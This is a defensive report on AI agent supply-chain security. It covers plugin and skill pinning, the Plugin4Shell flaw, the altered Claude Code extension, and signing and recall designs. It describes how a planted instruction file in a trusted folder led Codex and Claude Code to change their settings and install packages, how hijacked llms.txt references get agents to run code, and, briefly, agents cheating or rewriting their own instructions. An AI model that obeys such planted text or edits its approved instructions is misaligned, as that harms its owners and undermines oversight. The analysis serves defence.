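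Owners have reason to doubt the scanners' warnings as well as their clean ratings. OpenClaw's security team, whose figures Taneja and Weber cite, found that only one scanner had flagged the skill in 81.9% of cases. Yang and colleagues report that one of ClawHub's scanners gives at least one high-risk finding for 50.4% of skills, while another does so for 28.0%. When they tested the scanners on skills already known to be malicious or harmless, the best one that a public marketplace uses missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones.

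Because malicious skills seem to be rare, most warnings at those error rates would be false alarms. If one skill in 1,000 is malicious, roughly the rate that the 95 confirmed cases suggest, then among 100,000 skills the scanner would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 17,800. Only about one warning in 190 would concern a malicious skill. The harmless skills in the test may not be typical of a marketplace, and the true number of malicious skills could be higher than the confirmed count. Li and colleagues mention a campaign in July 2026 whose skills were installed more than 1.7 million times before anyone disrupted it. Still, an owner who sees this many false alarms will probably start to click past them.

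### Guidance files that name unclaimed packages

In AIR's experiment, the skill's author also controlled the linked page. An outsider can also take over a linked page without changing the text that links to it.

Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which briefly describes a product for AI agents and often explains how to install it. Agents read this file instead of the full documentation because it is quicker and cheaper. Researchers at the security company Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 references to software packages that were missing, misspelt, out of date or now kept elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* (September 2026). At most 2.8% of the files were affected, since some may have contained several of these references.

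Some of the references were to package names that nobody had registered, and others were to web addresses whose owners had let them lapse. In both cases, the first person to claim the name could decide what an agent received when it followed the instructions. A file that was correct when its author wrote it can become dangerous years later if a company closes and its domain name goes back on sale.

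Legitimate companies' llms.txt files are sending agents to domain names that criminals can buy. FireEye had earlier used the same weakness against criminals by buying the domain names that Srizbi's bots would try next.

Pandex claimed some of the names and put test packages there that reported back when somebody ran them. The first report came four minutes later. It may not have come from an agent, since security companies also install new packages automatically to inspect them, and such a check could look much like an agent. Pandex says that agents at Fortune 500 companies ran its packages. The researchers also found one case in which somebody had already used the method to spread real malware.

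The companies that own the files could easily correct 237 references, but new ones will keep appearing as products change names and firms close. Each company would have to keep checking its file, including the parts it has not edited.

### A trusted folder with a new file in it

Users can also approve a folder. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex look for an instruction file in the folder where they are working, and Codex follows it only if the user has marked the folder as trusted. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) summarises an October report by the company Forever Security, which had found a hostile instruction file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Once a user has worked with Codex in the Downloads folder, that folder counts as trusted, but a website can put a new file there without a click from the user.

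The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained instructions for Codex to change its settings and install a malicious package. Forever's product stopped the installation. The researchers did not know how the file had got there. They recreated the attack in an isolated environment, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious one, and Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. They also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, which changed its settings as instructed in about half of the tests.

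Forever, which sells protection against such attacks, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are supposed to obey these files and browsers are supposed to save downloads. That seems too generous to the agents' makers. An agent could record a hash of the instruction file when the user first trusts the folder, then ask again if the file changes or a new one appears. Developers who edit their own instruction files every day would find the question annoying, but it would rarely come up for a Downloads folder.

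### The altered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's official extension marketplace served an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, from 09:27 to 20:35 UTC.

The copy ran the attacker's code as soon as the editor loaded it. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the code sent the attacker details about the computer and tried to set up lasting remote access. The attempt to set up remote access failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. Parts of the attacker's software still stayed on the computer, and removing the extension did not necessarily remove them. Hall (2026) points out in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that an extension has the same permissions as the editor and the person using it, so it can read local files and source code. Hall works for Phorion, the security company that discovered the altered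 copy.

Unlike the attack on Amazon Q Developer, this one did not depend on a language model obeying anything.

Most of the people affected probably did nothing that day to install the update, because Cursor updates extensions automatically by default. *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* (Heaton, 2026) notes that they were using the official extension from their editor's official marketplace, and "it changed underneath them". A company that allowed only approved extensions would not have been protected either, because this one had already been approved.

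Cursor put the number of users affected at no more than 5,000. That figure includes everyone who requested the versions in question that day, some of whom may have received a clean copy. It is better than many figures for similar attacks because Cursor ran the server and could count requests for particular files. Nobody has published a lower estimate of how many computers ran the code.

Automatic updates also helped end the incident. Anthropic released a newer version, 2.1.314, several hours after the altered copy appeared, and editors that installed it automatically would have replaced the altered extension. The update did not remove what the attacker's code had already left on a machine, so affected users still needed Cursor's repair program.

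### What the companies said, and the cause

For two weeks the cause was unclear. The altered copy appeared under Anthropic's verified name, and on 30 October one independent researcher published a post titled "Anthropic hacked". An Anthropic engineer denied this and wrote that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to publish a copy that Anthropic had neither built nor released. Heaton notes that Microsoft found no altered versions in its own extension marketplace, which supported the denial.

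On 13 November, Cursor explained the breach in *An update on our recent security incident*. The company had given an access key to Fireworks, a supplier that trained and ran AI models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy records of coding sessions from a storage area that the two companies shared. A few of those records contained passwords or keys that should have been removed. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials there. One of those credentials gave access to the marketplace's cache, which stores ready copies so that the server can answer faster.

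The attacker put the altered files directly into that cache. The marketplace takes its extensions from Open VSX, a public collection that several editors share, which never contained the altered files. Anthropic's account and release process were not involved. The attacker altered the extension at a point after the publisher's account, which earlier commentators had reasonably assumed was the last checkpoint before users.

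This is close to the malicious mirror that Cappos and colleagues described in 2008, in which a server that is supposed to only pass on other people's files supplies different ones. A signature made with Anthropic's key and checked by the editor should have exposed the change, because the attacker had Cursor's credentials but not Anthropic's. The backdoor in the Orion updates was harder to detect this way because SolarWinds itself had signed it.

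The attacker's route is now known, with some gaps. Cursor does not name the attacker or explain how Fireworks came to expose the key. The account is Cursor's own, though the company brought in outside investigators. It is credible on the main point because Cursor blames its own systems and supplier and clears Anthropic. If Cursor lists the events in chronological order, it had already noticed an intruder and started cancelling credentials when the attacker used one that still worked.

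The companies' first notices were incomplete. Cursor initially reported an incident affecting one version of one extension, 2.1.313, and said there was no evidence that others were affected. It added version 2.1.312 the next day. Cursor did not disclose until November that the attacker had also taken customer data, including session records from fewer than 0.05% of users who had not turned on its privacy mode. AWS had likewise corrected its first notice about Amazon Q within days. An owner deciding whether to check a machine should probably assume that the first list of affected versions is incomplete.

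Cursor says the attacker never reached the system that releases the editor or the keys that sign those releases. Such access could have made the damage much greater. Cursor checked every other extension in the marketplace, found them authentic and rebuilt the store.

### Whether a delay would have helped

Heaton recommends that companies set code editors to wait before installing a new version. Cursor withdrew the altered copy after 11 hours, so a machine that waited a day would not have received it.

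Delaying an update works when somebody else finds the problem during the wait. A one-day delay would not have stopped the M.E.Doc or Orion backdoors, which went unnoticed for months. If everyone waited, there would also be fewer early victims who could raise the alarm, though researchers can inspect a new version without installing it on a working machine. A delay also holds back urgent repairs, as a staged rollout does, so a company would need a way to let those through.

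In the Cursor case, the attacker altered files under version numbers that Anthropic had also used for genuine releases. An editor that measures the wait from a version's first release would have accepted the altered file if the genuine 2.1.312 had already been out for longer than the wait. A version pin that records only the number would not have blocked the file either. The wait has to start when the file itself first appears, so the editor must compare hashes and restart the count whenever the hash changes.

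## 2026: version pins, signatures and central settings for agents

A version pin specifies the exact version of a file or package that an agent may load. How much protection it gives depends on what it records.

| What the pin records | What can still change |
|---|---|
| A web address | Everything, as with Moltbook's heartbeat file |
| A branch name, such as "main" | Everything, whenever the author adds to that branch |
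| A version number | The files behind the number, as in Cursor's marketplace |
| A hash of the files | Nothing in the files, if the agent checks the hash |

Many projects run automated jobs on GitHub that refer to somebody else's code by the branch name "main" (Red Hat, 2026). Each run executes whatever is on that branch at the time, often with access to passwords or keys.

To pin a skill by its content, a reviewer reads the whole folder, including any scripts, and computes a hash from it. The reviewer records the hash somewhere the skill's author cannot edit, such as a company's own catalogue. An agent that downloads the skill computes the hash again and refuses to load the folder if the result differs. The agent does not need to trust the server or the domain name, because it checks the files it received. It should repeat the check every time it loads the skill, since another program, or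 the agent itself, may have edited the saved copy.

A pin like this would have kept Moltbook from changing its agents' instructions without their owners' approval. It would not have stopped AIR's experiment, because AIR rewrote a web page that the skill linked to and left the skill itself unchanged. To cover linked material, a reviewer has to copy it into the folder or pin each item separately. This would be a lot of work, because about half of the skills PromptArmor examined use an outside package or web address.

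### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents often install plugins from Git repositories. A plugin can bundle skills with other tools. Git gives each saved version of a project, called a commit, a 40-character hash. A marketplace can pin a plugin to a reviewed commit, and users should then get that version whatever the author adds later.

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that four popular coding agents did not enforce these pins. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make an agent load different code while the pin still appeared to hold. The code ran with the user's permissions, without the user having to click on anything. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as one line of code that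 compares what is on the disk with the pin and stops if they differ.

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Fix |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None found by 27 September |
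| Gemini CLI | None planned, because Google is retiring it |

It is unclear whether GitHub has fixed Copilot since then. At the time, its documentation still said that later changes to the repository's branches would not affect a pinned installation.

The flaw is well established, since Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their software and OpenAI's public changelog mentions the new check. Its practical importance is harder to judge. AIR writes of millions of vulnerable agents, but that figure reflects how many people use these products, not how many agents anyone attacked. AIR also sells a marketplace and a filter that it says the flaw did not affect. An attacker first had to control the repository of a plugin that people already used, for example by stealing the maintainer's account or taking over a project that had changed hands. This is plausible, as AIR cites its own earlier research reporting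 that somebody had hijacked 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents, by taking over their repositories.

Many plugins may have had no pin to bypass. In August, Red Hat warned that Claude Code's plugin updates had no version pinning or content hash, so anyone who reinstalled a plugin got whatever its repository then contained. But AIR describes pinning as the industry's standard answer to this problem. Both can be right if pins are optional, as Digital Matters describes them, and the agent takes the latest code when a marketplace has not set a pin.

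Before release, the developers could have offered each agent a plugin that did not match its pin and checked that the agent refused it. This simple test would have exposed the flaw. Tests that use only correct files cannot show whether a safety check rejects incorrect ones.

### What Agent Plugins 1.0 requires

While the vendors dealt with AIR's report, several of them also agreed on a common plugin format. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) dates the format's publication to 6 August and names AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, as partners. Google joined as a core maintainer the same day. A developer can now package a plugin once for several agents instead of rearranging it for each.

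A plugin in this format is a folder with a manifest, a short file that describes the plugin, and fixed places for skills and for connections to MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. The manifest has only two required fields, the plugin's name and the version of the specification it follows. The plugin's own version number is optional. Products can use it to check for updates but must not reject a plugin just because the number has an unusual format.

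The manifest can have ten fields, none of which is for a hash or a signature. If a publisher adds a signature field anyway, Agent Plugins requires products to report it and otherwise ignore it. A publisher can put a signature in the part of the manifest reserved for a particular product, but other products will ignore that too. Kirschner (2026) confirms in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* that the omission is deliberate. The format leaves installation, updates, publisher identity and signatures to each product.

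There are good reasons for some of this. A hash inside the plugin would add little, because anyone who can replace the plugin can also replace the hash, so the hash belongs in the marketplace's catalogue. A narrow standard is also easier for competitors to agree on, and a more demanding one can be slow to catch on, as The Update Framework was. Kirschner writes that new features should start from a need that several products share. Signatures seem to qualify, because if every product invents its own method, a developer who packages a plugin once will still have to sign it several times. Many developers probably won't bother, whereas PyPI's attestations spread because they were automatic.

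The specification requires a plugin's files to stay inside the plugin's own folder. It also bars products from downloading new rules for reading the manifest while they load a plugin, so a remote server cannot change how an agent interprets the manifest. But the format does not isolate the programs that a plugin starts. A plugin can also connect to a remote MCP server, and the server's operator can change that server without touching the plugin's files.

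Each installed plugin that runs a local program gets a data folder, where it can keep downloaded packages and generated code. The product must preserve this folder through updates, which could make repairs harder because a corrected version inherits anything harmful that a bad version left there. The product may, but need not, delete the folder when the user uninstalls the plugin.

In August the project listed VS Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex and Kiro as compatible products. According to Kirschner, the list tracks which components and connection types each product supports. A company that wants to know which products verify a publisher's signature will have to ask each vendor.

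### Signed skills that still count as untrusted

Enclawed, an open-source agent framework, does check signatures. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a similar system that any agent software could adopt. Metere's company makes enclawed, so he has a stake in the design, but he sets out its rules in enough detail for others to criticise.

Each skill has a manifest listing what it may do, such as reading files in one folder, contacting a particular server or making a payment. One signature covers both the manifest and the skill's contents. At startup, before the agent reads anything from outside, the software checks that it recognises the signer, that the signature matches and that the signer was authorised to approve this skill. If any check fails, it refuses to load the skill. It also rejects an old manifest once it has seen a newer one, which prevents replay attacks.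 However, the manifest's five required fields do not include an expiry date, so an attacker who keeps offering the same version could keep a fix from agents for longer than under The Update Framework.

Metere points out that a valid signature shows only that somebody endorsed the skill at some point, not how the skill behaves. The software therefore also checks how thoroughly somebody has verified the skill before treating it as trusted.

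| Level | What somebody has done | When a person must approve an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | No check of the skill's behaviour | Always |
| Declared | A trusted signer has read the skill and vouches for its list of actions | When the action is not on the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with hostile inputs | When the action is not on the list |
| Formal | A machine-checked proof shows that the skill keeps to its list | When the action is not on the list |

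Metere called the formal level aspirational in May 2026. The paper is also inconsistent about actions that are not on the list. In one passage the software refuses them outright, and in another it asks a person for approval. Refusing is safer because a busy owner may approve a request without reading it.

The main reason for having levels is to keep owners from approving requests without reading them. Suppose an agent takes 40 irreversible actions a day, 38 of which are on its skill's list. If the skill is unverified, the owner gets 40 requests a day and will soon start clicking through them. If the skill is at the declared level, the owner gets two and can reasonably be expected to read them. The drawback is that no one reviews the other 38 actions before they happen, so much depends on how carefully the signer read the skill.

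Metere also wants software to check an agent's log against what the agent did. Every effect on the outside world must match an action that the log records as approved and carried out, and every such action must have actually happened. This would catch an agent that bypassed the approval system, but not a harmful use of a permitted action. For example, if a skill is allowed to send email and its text leads the agent to email a confidential file to a stranger, the log can still be complete and correct.

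Under the proposal, a skill cannot change during a session. This stops an agent from rewriting its own instructions and carrying on as if they were still the approved ones, which is a risk with software such as OpenClaw, where agents can edit their standing tasks. But a repair also has to wait for the next session, so an agent that runs for three weeks without a restart could follow a faulty skill the whole time. Anthropic's Claude Code, by contrast, replaces an edited account skill during a session.

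### The model that reads the signed text

A signer approves a skill's text, but an agent's behavior also depends on the model that reads it. In *SKILL-INJECT*, some models obeyed plainly harmful instructions far more often than others. A pinned skill can therefore start to behave differently when the provider replaces the model's weights, even though its hash still matches. Any tests the signer ran apply only to the models tested.

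An owner can also pin the model if the provider offers fixed versions. This keeps the test results relevant until the provider retires the version, but it keeps the agent on an older model when a newer one might resist hostile text better.

Careful signers can also approve a harmful sentence without realising it. Three signers would probably all have approved the true statement that led many of Vaid's agents to cheat, so requiring three signatures would not have helped. Testing the text on the fleet's models before anyone signed it might have helped. The signers could then sign the text and a record of the models tested and the results, and repeat the test whenever a model changes.

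### The case for central updates

Plugin4Shell is also a good argument against pinning everything. Anthropic released its fix 93 days before AIR published the flaw, and Claude Code normally installs updates in the background, so most of its users were probably protected before attackers could read about it. A company that had pinned Claude Code itself to an older version would still have had the flaw in September, which would have made its plugin pins unreliable.

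That company would have had little reason to hurry, because Digital Matters found that the release notes for version 2.1.179 do not mention the fix. Keeping quiet made sense while other agents were still vulnerable to the same flaw, but it works only if most people accept updates without knowing what is in them.

With central updates, a provider can also have a few specialists examine one text, while 10,000 owners who pin their own copies would each have to understand every change. An owner who approves new versions without reading them gets the delay of pinning but little of the protection. That delay carries its own risk, since Conficker and NotPetya both exploited computers that lacked an available update.

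Requiring owners to approve each version can greatly increase the time agents run with known flaws. As a rough estimate, suppose a fleet of 10,000 agents needs 12 urgent repairs a year. With hourly polling, an agent waits half an hour for each repair on average, so the fleet runs with known flaws for 12 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 60,000 agent-hours a year. If owners have to approve each version and take five days on average, the total is 12 × 10,000 × 120 = 14.4 million agent-hours.

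Now suppose that the central server also sends out a hostile text for four hours once a year, which puts the fleet under that text for 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 agent-hours, and that owners with pinned files would have rejected it. Pinning does less harm overall only if an hour under the hostile text is worse than

(14,400,000 − 60,000) / 40,000 ≈ 360

hours with an unrepaired flaw. It could easily be that much worse. A flaw harms only the agents that somebody attacks, while a hostile instruction goes to all of them, and a single irreversible act may be enough.

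The answer depends heavily on how often a fleet needs urgent repairs. If it needs one a year instead of 12, the threshold falls from 360 to about 30. Programs have security flaws often enough to make a strong case for automatic updates, but the case is weaker for a page of instructions. None of Moltbook's changes to its files in early 2026 looks like a repair that could not have waited a few days.

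### Recalling a skill

Removing a malicious skill from a marketplace stops new installs from there, but does not by itself delete the copies that people already have. Li and colleagues describe a campaign in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills in a major marketplace to steal credentials. Because users approve a skill only once, an agent that already had one of these skills could keep loading it after the marketplace took it down. AWS had the same problem with the bad version of its coding assistant in 2025. The manifest in the common plugin format has no field for marking a plugin as withdrawn.

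A marketplace could run a simple recall system by publishing a signed list of the hashes of withdrawn skills. Agents would fetch the list every hour and refuse to load any skill on it. One entry would cover every exact copy of a skill, including copies in other collections, which matters because so many skills are duplicates. An attacker could get around an entry by changing one character, so the marketplace would also have to look for near-copies.

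The list would be an instruction channel with a single source, but a much less dangerous one than Moltbook's heartbeat file, because someone who captured it could switch skills off but could not give agents anything new to do. Switching off the wrong skill can still cause harm, for example if it contains the steps for checking a payment, so the agent should stop the task and tell its owner instead of carrying on without the skill. The list would also need an expiry date, or whoever controlled the server could hide new entries by sending an old copy. Recalling a skill would not protect credentials it had already stolen.

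### Settings that a company controls

Companies can already restrict their employees' agents centrally. If an administrator learns that a skill makes Claude Code run a dangerous command, they can add a rule that blocks the command on every running, connected instance at its next hourly check. The rule works whichever copy of the skill a user has.

A new restriction cannot reach a machine that has lost contact with the server. Someone who can block Claude Code's connection can therefore keep older, looser rules in force, unless the organisation has set the program to refuse to start without fresh settings. OpenAI's Codex 0.147.0 takes a middle course for at least some failures by denying network access when a policy update fails. The agent can then still edit local files but cannot send them anywhere.

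In November, GitHub began letting enterprise administrators require that Copilot's skills, hooks and MCP servers arrive only through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. Administrators can also send a record of agents' actions to Microsoft's Agent 365, which gives them evidence that does not depend on the user's machine. The plugin requirement makes additions to Copilot easier to review, but it also makes the plugin system more important to attackers. If Copilot still does not check its pins, the setting sends all of a company's additions through the mechanism that failed in Plugin4Shell.

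Projects can have their own settings too. The release notes *github github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0* describe a file in a trusted repository that can add web addresses, MCP servers and skills to the blocklists of Copilot's command-line program. A hostile addition to these lists could obstruct users but not loosen a restriction. The file can also choose the model, which is riskier because an attacker could pick one that follows hostile text more readily.

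A channel that can only add restrictions is therefore a good candidate for fast central control, while new instructions can usually wait until they have been checked. Restrictions still need testing, as the Google Cloud outage of June 2025 showed.

The company that runs a model can halt agents without waiting for them to check for new settings, because an agent needs new output from the model before it can take its next step. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, only about 97 of 10,000 agents on an hourly schedule would check for new settings. But halting the model does not stop a script that an agent has already started, and a provider cannot halt a model that runs on the owner's own hardware. A mistaken halt would also cause an outage for every job it covered.

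### Four designs compared

The table compares four ways of getting instructions to a fleet, for the case where an intruder captures the server but not the signing keys.

| Design | An intruder captures the server | The operator approves a bad text | The fleet needs an urgent repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned fetching | Every agent that checks in gets the intruder's text | The whole fleet gets it within one polling interval | Arrives within one interval |
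| One signing key | Agents reject new text, but the intruder can withhold repairs | The whole fleet gets it within one interval | Arrives within one interval, once the keyholder signs |
| Threshold signing with staged rollout | Agents reject new text, and an expiry date reveals withheld repairs | Another signer may object, and the first stage may reveal a visible fault | Takes a few hours, once enough people sign |
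| Pinned local files | Agents keep their approved text | Nobody gets it without approving it, but mistakes in the current text remain | Takes days, and some owners never install it |

Unsigned fetching is the worst choice for anything that can act on its owner's machine. Its only advantage is speed, and signing with one key is almost as fast. But a single key protects against a compromised server only if the operator keeps it somewhere else. If the key is on the server, as it was at Fedora in 2008, an intruder who can use it can sign any text and the agents will accept it. A single key also gives no protection against its owner, so it would not help if a service like Moltbook were sold to someone with different intentions.

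Threshold signing with a staged rollout does best overall for a large fleet. Suppose that a repair goes to 100 of 10,000 agents in the first hour, another 900 in the second and the rest in the third, with every agent polling hourly. An agent then waits about 2.4 hours on average, compared with half an hour if everyone gets the repair at once. The extra delay is small compared with the five days assumed for pinned files. Collecting signatures adds some time, especially if the key holders are asleep, so an operator who expects emergencies needs enough signers in different time zones. As with Orion, signing and staging will not reliably catch a text that every signer believes is harmless and that does nothing visible during the first stages.

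Pinned files suit instructions that rarely need urgent changes and owners who will read a new version. They may also be the only realistic option for a service with a single maintainer, who has nobody else to sign updates. The agent can still poll the server, but only to check for a new version. If it finds one, it shows its owner the differences and keeps following the old text until the owner approves the new one. On Moltbook, owners would have received about six approval requests in five weeks, few enough for most of them to read.
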